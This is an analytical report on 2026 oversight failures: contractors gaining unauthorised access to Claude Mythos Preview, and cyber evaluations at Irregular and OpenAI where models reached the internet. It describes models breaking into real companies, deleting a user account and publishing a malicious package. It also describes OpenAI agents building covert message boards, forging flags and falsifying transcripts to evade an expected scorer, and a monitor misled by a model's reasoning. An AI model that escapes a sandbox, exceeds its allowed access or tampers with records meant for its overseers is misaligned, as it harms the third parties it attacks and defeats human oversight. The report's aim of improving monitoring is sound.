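Outside testers can also warn more than one company about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented those releases. An OpenAI employee who had found the flaw would probably have needed the company's permission to warn Google.

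## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor

Outside testers and labellers need access to a model to do their work, and the developer needs to know who is using that access and be able to revoke it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a group of unauthorised users claimed to have been using Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most closely guarded models, for two weeks. It began investigating a vendor's systems.

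Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Mozilla said it used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Because attackers could use the same abilities, Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public and instead gave it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the programme had 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations had access. The defenders would have a head start over attackers only if Anthropic could control who used the model.

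### Bloomberg's source and Anthropic's reply

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the source also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

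The source was apparently one of the people involved. Bloomberg, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, wrote that the group relied partly on access "the person had as a worker at a third-party contractor for Anthropic". SiliconANGLE reports that this contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. The other members belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord that hunted for information about unreleased models. The group found Mythos by combining the worker's access with online detective work.

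The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in late April. Other parts of the story depend more on the word of someone with an obvious interest in sounding harmless, and perhaps impressive. These include the claims that the group had done no hacking with Mythos and could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

On 22 April Anthropic said only that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments and had detected no breach outside that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It neither named the vendor nor said whether it had cut the group off. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Anthropic had apparently missed two weeks of use inside the vendor's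 environment, so its failure to detect a breach elsewhere is weaker evidence that none occurred.

### The earlier breach at Mercor

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, hackers had stolen information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, the labelling platform, and the group used it to work out where to find Mythos.

At the start of April, Mercor confirmed a breach that might have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source program. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the tampering with LiteLLM to the group TeamPCP and the intrusion into Mercor to another group, Lapsus$. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including the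 profiles and personal information of people Mercor had recruited. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Mercor also held material belonging to its clients, and the same article, citing Wired, says the hackers may have taken details of how developers train their models. A labelling platform's instructions can reveal a lot about those methods. If a developer ordered 2,000 tax questions with a rule that the model must ask for any missing facts before answering, a rival could infer that the developer's current model tends to guess, and could copy the rule. It isn't clear from these reports which developers' methods the hackers obtained, if any.

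Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated. Two people told Wired that the pause was indefinite (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI was investigating its own exposure but had not paused its projects at that point.

Meta's pause shows that a client can quickly withdraw work from a platform. The pause kept new material from Mercor but could not recover anything the hackers had copied, and Meta presumably needed Mercor's records to find out what they took. The breach may also have harmed Anthropic in a way that inspecting any single vendor would not have revealed. If Bloomberg's account is right, information held by Mercor helped people misuse access that Anthropic had granted through what seems to have been a different contractor.

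### Anthropic's August disclosure

Anthropic gave more detail in an August Risk Report covering February to July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password-like code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks.

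This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported. The month, the model, the outside tip and the use of more than one model all match. SiliconANGLE describes a contractor that evaluates models and Anthropic mentions labelling vendors, but rating a model's answers could be called either evaluating or labelling. However, The Next Web's account of the disclosure mentions only contractors, while the group Bloomberg described also included outsiders. If these were separate incidents, people used Mythos Preview without permission at least twice soon after its announcement.

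The two accounts also differ on where the weakness was. In April Anthropic referred to a vendor's environment, but in August it described a flaw on "our human feedback platforms", the systems on which contractors judge its models' answers. If Anthropic ran the faulty software, the vendor may have had little chance to prevent the misuse, except by choosing and supervising its workers better.

Anthropic had also overlooked a larger problem on the same platforms, where it had run 133 million contractor chats without the filters that block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February during the gap. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low"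 to "low".

The filters were missing because Anthropic failed to inspect its own platforms, which it could have done without a vendor's help. An employee using the same platform would presumably have had the same unfiltered access. The Next Web's account does not show whether any contractor asked for dangerous help.

### Knowing who is using a model

Anthropic runs Mythos as an online service, so it could in principle see every request and refuse any of them. This is less useful if a contractor shares a valid login, because a stranger's requests then look like the contractor's and arrive through a channel that Anthropic expects to be busy.

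The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple jobs, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. A filter for malicious code requests would not have flagged these jobs, so Anthropic would have needed to notice that the user was unauthorised. Outlier has the same difficulty with borrowed accounts.

If a vendor's 200 testers shared one API key and one of them passed it to some friends, Anthropic might see a few hundred extra requests among many thousands, with no names attached. To stop them, it would have to cancel the key, which would halt the work of all 200 testers. If each tester had a separate key, Anthropic could cancel one without interrupting the others, and it might notice if a key was in use around the clock. Someone could still lend out a personal key, unless it worked only on the vendor's computers. Because Anthropic did not name the vendor in April, outsiders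 can't check which of these precautions were in place.

A developer can also limit each key to the models its holder is working on. The contractors in the August disclosure used models outside their assigned work, so the key they obtained evidently had no such limit, or the limit failed. All these precautions take time, because somebody must issue keys, record who joins and leaves, and help testers who are locked out. A developer that wants thousands of labels within days will be tempted to skip them.

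Anthropic didn't know who was using the model, so it lost part of its power to inspect and, as a result, part of its power to direct. It could have cancelled a key at any time but had no reason to until someone told it about the misuse. In the case Bloomberg reported, a participant gave the story to a journalist, and in the August disclosure an outsider alerted Anthropic. Neither account credits Anthropic's or the vendor's monitoring with the discovery.

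There may have been little damage to correct. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Mythos-class model, and it concerned illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This fits the group's claim to have done nothing dangerous, but it is weak support because Anthropic published only a selection of notable cases.

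Anthropic later tightened its rules for outside testers, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations run in a vendor's environment. Under the rules, published in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must seal off the evaluation environment, state what the model may do, and monitor it as it works. The rules are designed to catch a misbehaving model and don't require testers to verify the identity of the person using it. The post does not mention the April access. It says that a company-wide security drive begun in early April had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

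### Leaks by Anthropic itself

Anthropic's own staff had also exposed secrets that spring. On 31 March, a week before the Mythos announcement, a security researcher found that the company had accidentally published 513,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool, according to *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*. Anyone could download the package containing the code. Two days later Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the country would lose a competitive edge if others replicated Claude, Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported. Mythos itself had first become public knowledge when Fortune found details of it in an open database.

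Outsiders noticed these lapses too. The source code was also harder to take back than access to Mythos. Anthropic could lock people out of Mythos by cancelling their keys, but removing the package would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. As far as the reports show, nobody copied the model itself.

The source code leak was an accident, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would catch an employee who deliberately lent a login to friends. An employer owns the computers its staff use, knows when someone leaves, and can dismiss them. Contractors answer to a vendor, which has to pass on what it knows. But employees often have access to more valuable things. Anthropic says its security drive reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to systems holding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals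 the weights can run the model without Anthropic's servers, so cancelling a key will not stop them.

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access, whoever employs them. David Lindner, head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies in Project Glasswing probably had access to Mythos, so a leak was almost inevitable. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39 per cent with 500 people and about 86 per cent with 2,000. Replacing contractors with employees would reduce the risk only if employees were less likely to share access or the company needed fewer of them, and it would not reduce the risk from customers' staff.

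A later intrusion suggests that Anthropic sees more of what happens on its own systems than on a vendor's. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The contractors' route to Mythos had stayed open for several weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of in-house systems, because an agent probing a network is easier to spot than someone using a valid key for ordinary work, and Anthropic had spent months improving its security by then.

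## Irregular's faulty cyber evaluations for four developers

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Irregular, which it had asked to help test several Claude models, was using test computers that could reach the open internet. Anthropic had a record of everything the models did but had not known about this connection, which Claude models used to break into real organisations. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google did the same in Irregular's tests. This was a different gap in oversight from the Mythos Preview case, in which outsiders got hold of the model and Anthropic did not know who was using it.

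### How the tests worked

Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased models for AI developers. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a computer and find a piece of secret text, called the flag. Irregular designed the scenarios and built the private networks they ran on. The developers supplied the models and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

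Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which a malicious employee of a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from its main database. The model has to help the employee explore the company's systems, find the necessary keys and extract the data undetected. Irregular gave the model the invented company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses.

Anthropic contributed to the set-up. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's prompt incorrectly told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so a model that came across a real website had a reason to think it was fake and no instruction to leave it alone.

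Anthropic gives two explanations for the error that don't quite match. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, which would fit if Irregular had left the connection open on purpose, thinking Anthropic wanted a realistic test. But it also describes a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, which would fit an engineer getting a setting wrong by mistake. Irregular's account doesn't resolve this, because it calls the access unintentional yet argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Neither company has published the specification for the tests.

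### From the first intrusion to the last disclosure

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar incidents two days later.

OpenAI (2026) says it learned of the Irregular problem from a message the firm sent on 29 July. Meta's spokesman confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also got out, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Google was the last to confirm its case, according to Constantin's (2026) *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The table combines these accounts with Anthropic's.

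| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside organisation's machine | Anthropic |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Constantin |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
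| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the victims | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI |
| Early August | Meta confirms its incident | Engadget |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | Anthropic |
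| 18 September | Google confirms its incident | Constantin |

The connection was therefore open during some tests in January and again in the spring, and nobody at Irregular or the four developers is known to have noticed before late July. Irregular passed the news on within two days of Anthropic finding the problem.

The public waited longer than the developers to learn who was affected. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it apparently knew about Google's case when Martin asked, though it may have owed Google confidentiality. Irregular says it held back its own post until all the customers concerned had commented.

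### What the models did to real organisations

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The name Irregular invented for its target company happened to match a real company's domain name. After failing to find the flag where it was supposed to be, the model came across the real company's site and attacked it. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

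Anthropic published a fuller account in September. In the run it studied most closely, the model had also downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic had already identified this run in July but had not mentioned the deletion. Even a reviewer who knows which transcript to read may need to review it again to establish what damage the model did.

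Claude Mythos 5 did harm more indirectly, by publishing a malicious package in the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

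An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its simulated target unreachable. It then tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software kept the session going. The model reached an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

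The other developers have given less detail. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI described the case, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data. Meta's model exploited a weakness in an outside service.

The company whose name made it a target seems to have been attacked several times. Irregular acknowledges that different models targeted the domain and that the incident involved a few of its customers. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left. Each developer could see only its own model's attacks. Irregular was better placed to notice the repeated attacks but was not looking for them.

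The victims weren't much help as an alarm. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions.

### Six runs among 141,006

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that the model had broken into a real organisation in six of them. Anthropic already had the transcripts it needed to find these break-ins. It admitted in August that, before the review, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

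Anthropic has not published the size of that sample. If it had picked 1 per cent of these runs at random, it would have had about a 94 per cent chance (0.99<sup>6</sup>) of missing all six, by the audit formula used earlier for labels. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, it would have needed to pick about 39 per cent, or some 55,000 runs. The runs that did the damage were also long, with 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and one contained nearly 1,900 actions.

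Reading one of these runs might not have revealed the problem either, because a reviewer expects to see hacking in a hacking test, and a real target's web address may look no different from a simulated one's.

Random samples are useful for finding common faults, such as careless labels, but they are a poor way to find rare faults that do serious harm. A developer can't wait for those to become common.

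### Why targeted searches do better

Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting to search because it knew what to look for. A model that attacks a real company over the internet has to contact a real address, which leaves a trace.

The search was incomplete, though, because the AI agent that Anthropic used in July to find runs that might have had internet access missed some of them. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and so found the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

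It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from non-cyber evaluations and training runs. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A model that reviews another model's transcripts can be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A developer could reduce this risk by having one monitor read the reasoning and another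 check only the actions.

### Why network controls do better still

Searching transcripts after a test can only find damage that has already happened. A network that blocks outside connections prevents most of it, regardless of what the model writes about its situation. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies recommend strict allowlists routed through a monitored gateway, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An allowlist names the few connections a machine may make, and the gateway refuses all others.

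The gateway's alerts are also more useful than alerts about suspicious commands. Password guessing is normal in a hacking test, but attempts to contact an outside address are abnormal in a test that is supposed to be sealed, so someone can investigate each one.

Before a test, either company could have tried to open a public web page from one of the test machines to check that they were cut off from the internet. Claude discovered the connection by sending commands to those machines, so Anthropic could have done the same. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network before every evaluation.

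Irregular argues that a test without internet access may understate what a real attacker could do with the model. That is a reasonable argument for tests in which the developer has agreed to the access, but it doesn't excuse these tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both understood to be isolated. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping the models offline was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had since cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for containing models.

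The models in Irregular's tests did not have to defeat any barrier. A sealed network can also fail, as OpenAI's had when its models attacked Hugging Face.

### Irregular's account of the missed alarms

Irregular says developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that a test typically involves thousands of simulations or more across several models. If a test produced 3,000 transcripts and a person needed ten minutes to skim each one, skimming them all would take 500 hours, or seven people working nonstop for three days. Irregular therefore had good reason to rely on automatic alarms.

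It says those alarms were lost among many others, because ordinary security tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test. Anthropic's later experiments support this. When Anthropic ran the filters from its released models over the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, each filter flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns, including many from before the model reached the internet.

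Even a far more accurate alarm would raise mostly false alarms when the problem is this rare. If it caught all six bad runs in Anthropic's July review and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, reviewers would have to sort through about 1,400 false alarms to find those six. But this explanation applies only to alarms that look for hacking. Anthropic has since built monitors that look for attempts to leave the test environment or for unexpected internet access, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Irregular could have built similar monitors, although the need for them is much easier to see in hindsight.

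Irregular also says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, but it doesn't give the number of incidents or simulations. The rate is consistent with Anthropic's figures of six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but Anthropic's review was not limited to Irregular's tests.

The public disclosures imply a minimum of roughly ten affected runs, since Anthropic reported seven and the other three developers must have had at least one each. If Irregular's rate counts every affected run, ten or more would mean that it had carried out over 100,000 simulations. If it had carried out 500,000, the same rate would allow up to 50 affected runs. Readers cannot tell which total is closer, and a low rate does not lessen the harm to a company that a model has broken into.

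CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular says it has fixed the underlying issues but gives few details. The company's plans include more manual review, better records of each test's set-up and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security.

### One scenario or several

Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that all its customers' disclosures refer to the same underlying issue. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote in its July post that each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it describes the January test as another challenge in the same environment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all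 four.

Two faults probably explain the disagreement. In one scenario, an invented company name matched a real domain, which accounts for the Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's incident. The second fault, an open internet connection, must have affected at least four scenarios, because Mythos 5 did not need a confusing company name to publish its package, and neither the research model nor the early Opus 4.6 got out that way. Anthropic found that the latter two had used the same route to the internet, which suggests that the scenarios shared some infrastructure.

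Irregular says its post focuses on the scenario with the matching name, so it may have meant only that one. Its claim of a single underlying issue is plausible if the issue is the connection, but its claim of a single scenario is wrong, judging by Anthropic's evidence.

If the fault had been confined to one scenario, a developer could review the runs from that scenario and trust the rest, but if it was in shared infrastructure, the developer has to review everything Irregular ran on it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary published after the incidents, warns that a customer may not be able to find out whether its own tests passed through a faulty configuration. Anthropic could work this out partly because it had the transcripts. A developer that received only a report and a score would depend on Irregular to tell it.

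### A fault shared by four developers

Constantin argues that the incidents would tell us about what models can do if four laboratories had each lost control of a model, but that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers. The shared cause makes the incidents look less like four separate warnings. It also means that competitors who keep their work secret from one another had the same weak point without knowing it.

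If each developer had built its own environment, some might have left a connection open, but it is unlikely that all four would have made the same mistake in the same months. Sharing a vendor makes developers more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. A developer can't reduce this risk by auditing its own staff, and it may not know which of its rivals use the same firm.

Sharing a vendor also helped the correction spread. Irregular told OpenAI about Anthropic's discovery within two days, and says it told the other two developers in late July as well. Four in-house teams would have had no common contact, and the other developers might have learned of the problem only from a public post. This advantage depended on Anthropic reading its transcripts and telling Irregular. None of the other three has claimed to have found the problem independently.

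### Why it happened

Contracting itself may be partly to blame. Anthropic admitted that its security drive had overlooked outside evaluations most of all, which suggests that it paid less attention to work on somebody else's computers. When it later searched recent evaluations inside its own test environments, it found settings that models had exploited, but no case of a model breaking into an outside system. So its in-house tests had similar faults with less serious results.

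That comparison is weak evidence against using contractors. Anthropic was checking its own work, and its internal environments may have avoided serious harm by luck. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in an environment it ran itself. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR was also checking its own work, and its tests may give models less reason to attack anything, but the result does at least show that outside evaluation can be done without such incidents.

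A misunderstanding about the set-up can explain the false statement in Anthropic's prompt. This kind of error is easier to make between companies, because the person writing the prompt can't simply open the network settings. But people in different departments misunderstand each other too, and testing the connection would have revealed the error whoever ran the network.

Anthropic could also have written a better prompt without Irregular's help. In its replays of the Opus 4.7 run, a note from the operator forbidding access to the real site stopped the attack every time. With Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the named systems made the model stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time after three more of its own turns. A clear instruction at the start might therefore not have worked throughout a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

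Neglected monitoring best explains why the problem lasted for months. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its one layer of defence, and that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Irregular had the tighter deadline, but Anthropic had the records for as long as it wanted and did not review them thoroughly until after OpenAI's disclosure. When two companies share a job, each can assume that the other is watching, though neither has said that this happened.

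The models' behaviour made the consequences worse. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make its models behave as intended. In September it withdrew its confident claims about what Claude had believed. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the model's run, one at a time and without context, and they classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of a real system for about 1 per cent of its actions.

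Some of this traces back to a decision Anthropic made without any contractor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic chose it, although alignment tests showed a small decline. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In later simulations modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. The simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves.

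A well-sealed network would have prevented the intrusions even with Mythos 5 unchanged, so the network was the more important failure. Irregular was responsible for building it, and Anthropic was responsible for checking it.

### The reviews still to come

Irregular has promised a white paper on how to contain models during cyber evaluations, and OpenAI has said it will take part. A limited search of news coverage since September did not find the paper. Because it is meant as a guide to good practice, it may not include who left the connection open or how many runs were affected.

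METR's investigation may reveal more. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If it began around the announcement on 9 September, the eight weeks ended in early November, but the same search found no published results.

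Meanwhile, in October, three METR staff reviewed one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). This review is separate from the investigation, though the two are easy to confuse. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, and readers would never see a review it had vetoed. In this case it made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

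The incident investigation should give METR a much better view of Anthropic's side. Anthropic says METR has access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees. METR will probably also need Irregular's configuration records to find out how the test machines came to be online, and Irregular has not said whether it will share them.

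## Evaluation failures at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In the summer of 2026, as Irregular's faulty tests for four developers came to light, two other organisations lost control of cyber evaluations that they ran themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Two weeks later, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates developers' models, acted against real people and organisations online. At both organisations, the people responsible could talk to the testers, read the records and switch everything off, advantages one would expect an employer to have over a client.

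### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working alone through many steps, had its own isolated computer with no direct internet connection. It could install software from an internal store that OpenAI hosted using JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters, as it did for Irregular's tests.

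Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and the software store was one of the few things they could reach. They found they could leave notes for one another there, and later found that flaws in the store let them onto the internet. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

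METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part.

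Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back because they thought the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI emphasises a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online.

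The agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first of those servers to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

### Warnings that OpenAI's staff saw

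OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the behaviour for more than six weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | Security software flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
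| 5 July | After the store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the store with tighter limits and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual account activity connected with the store | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

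Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. The second description is more accurate for May and June, because people inside the company had seen what the agents were doing.

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its own role almost by chance. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. By then a week had passed since the attack ended. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI would still have found the credentials, but might have taken longer to work out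 what the agents had done with them.

Nearly everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so readers can treat the warnings it lists as a minimum.

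### What OpenAI was monitoring

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from security software that looks for unusual activity on a network or in accounts. Such software can detect this activity without showing what the agents intend. OpenAI also used models to read other models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated this monitoring on agents that its staff used for coding and had not properly extended it to training and tests.

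OpenAI says its current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. After the incident, it used hindsight to improve its ability to recognise this behaviour, so the claim is better evidence of what OpenAI could catch in the next incident of this kind than of what it could have caught in July.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed Anthropic's few bad runs, but it might have caught OpenAI's problem, which was far more common. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and 1,200 of them used the message board, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have included at least one of those agents about 91 per cent of the time. The agents mentioned the board openly in their reasoning, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Someone would have had to read the sample quickly, because each transcript was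 extremely long and the main board appeared on 8 July, only three days before the break-in began. OpenAI owned all the records, though, and could easily have done this.

The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined had been successfully altered in places to show a different command from the one that had run. All the alterations they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate record, but OpenAI doesn't explain this. Falsified transcripts are as much a problem for an employer as for a contractor's client, unless the employer can check them against logs that the agent can't reach.

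### What employment could have changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had access that clients of contractors often lack. On 27 June its responders traced a network alert to a particular evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the store to communicate. A client would have had to ask its vendor for the same information and wait for a reply. Despite this advantage, the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons.

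What they had learned doesn't seem to have spread far within the company. When the store crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so the responders treated the crash as an ordinary security breach and closed the flaws the agents had used. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and soon built a new message board.

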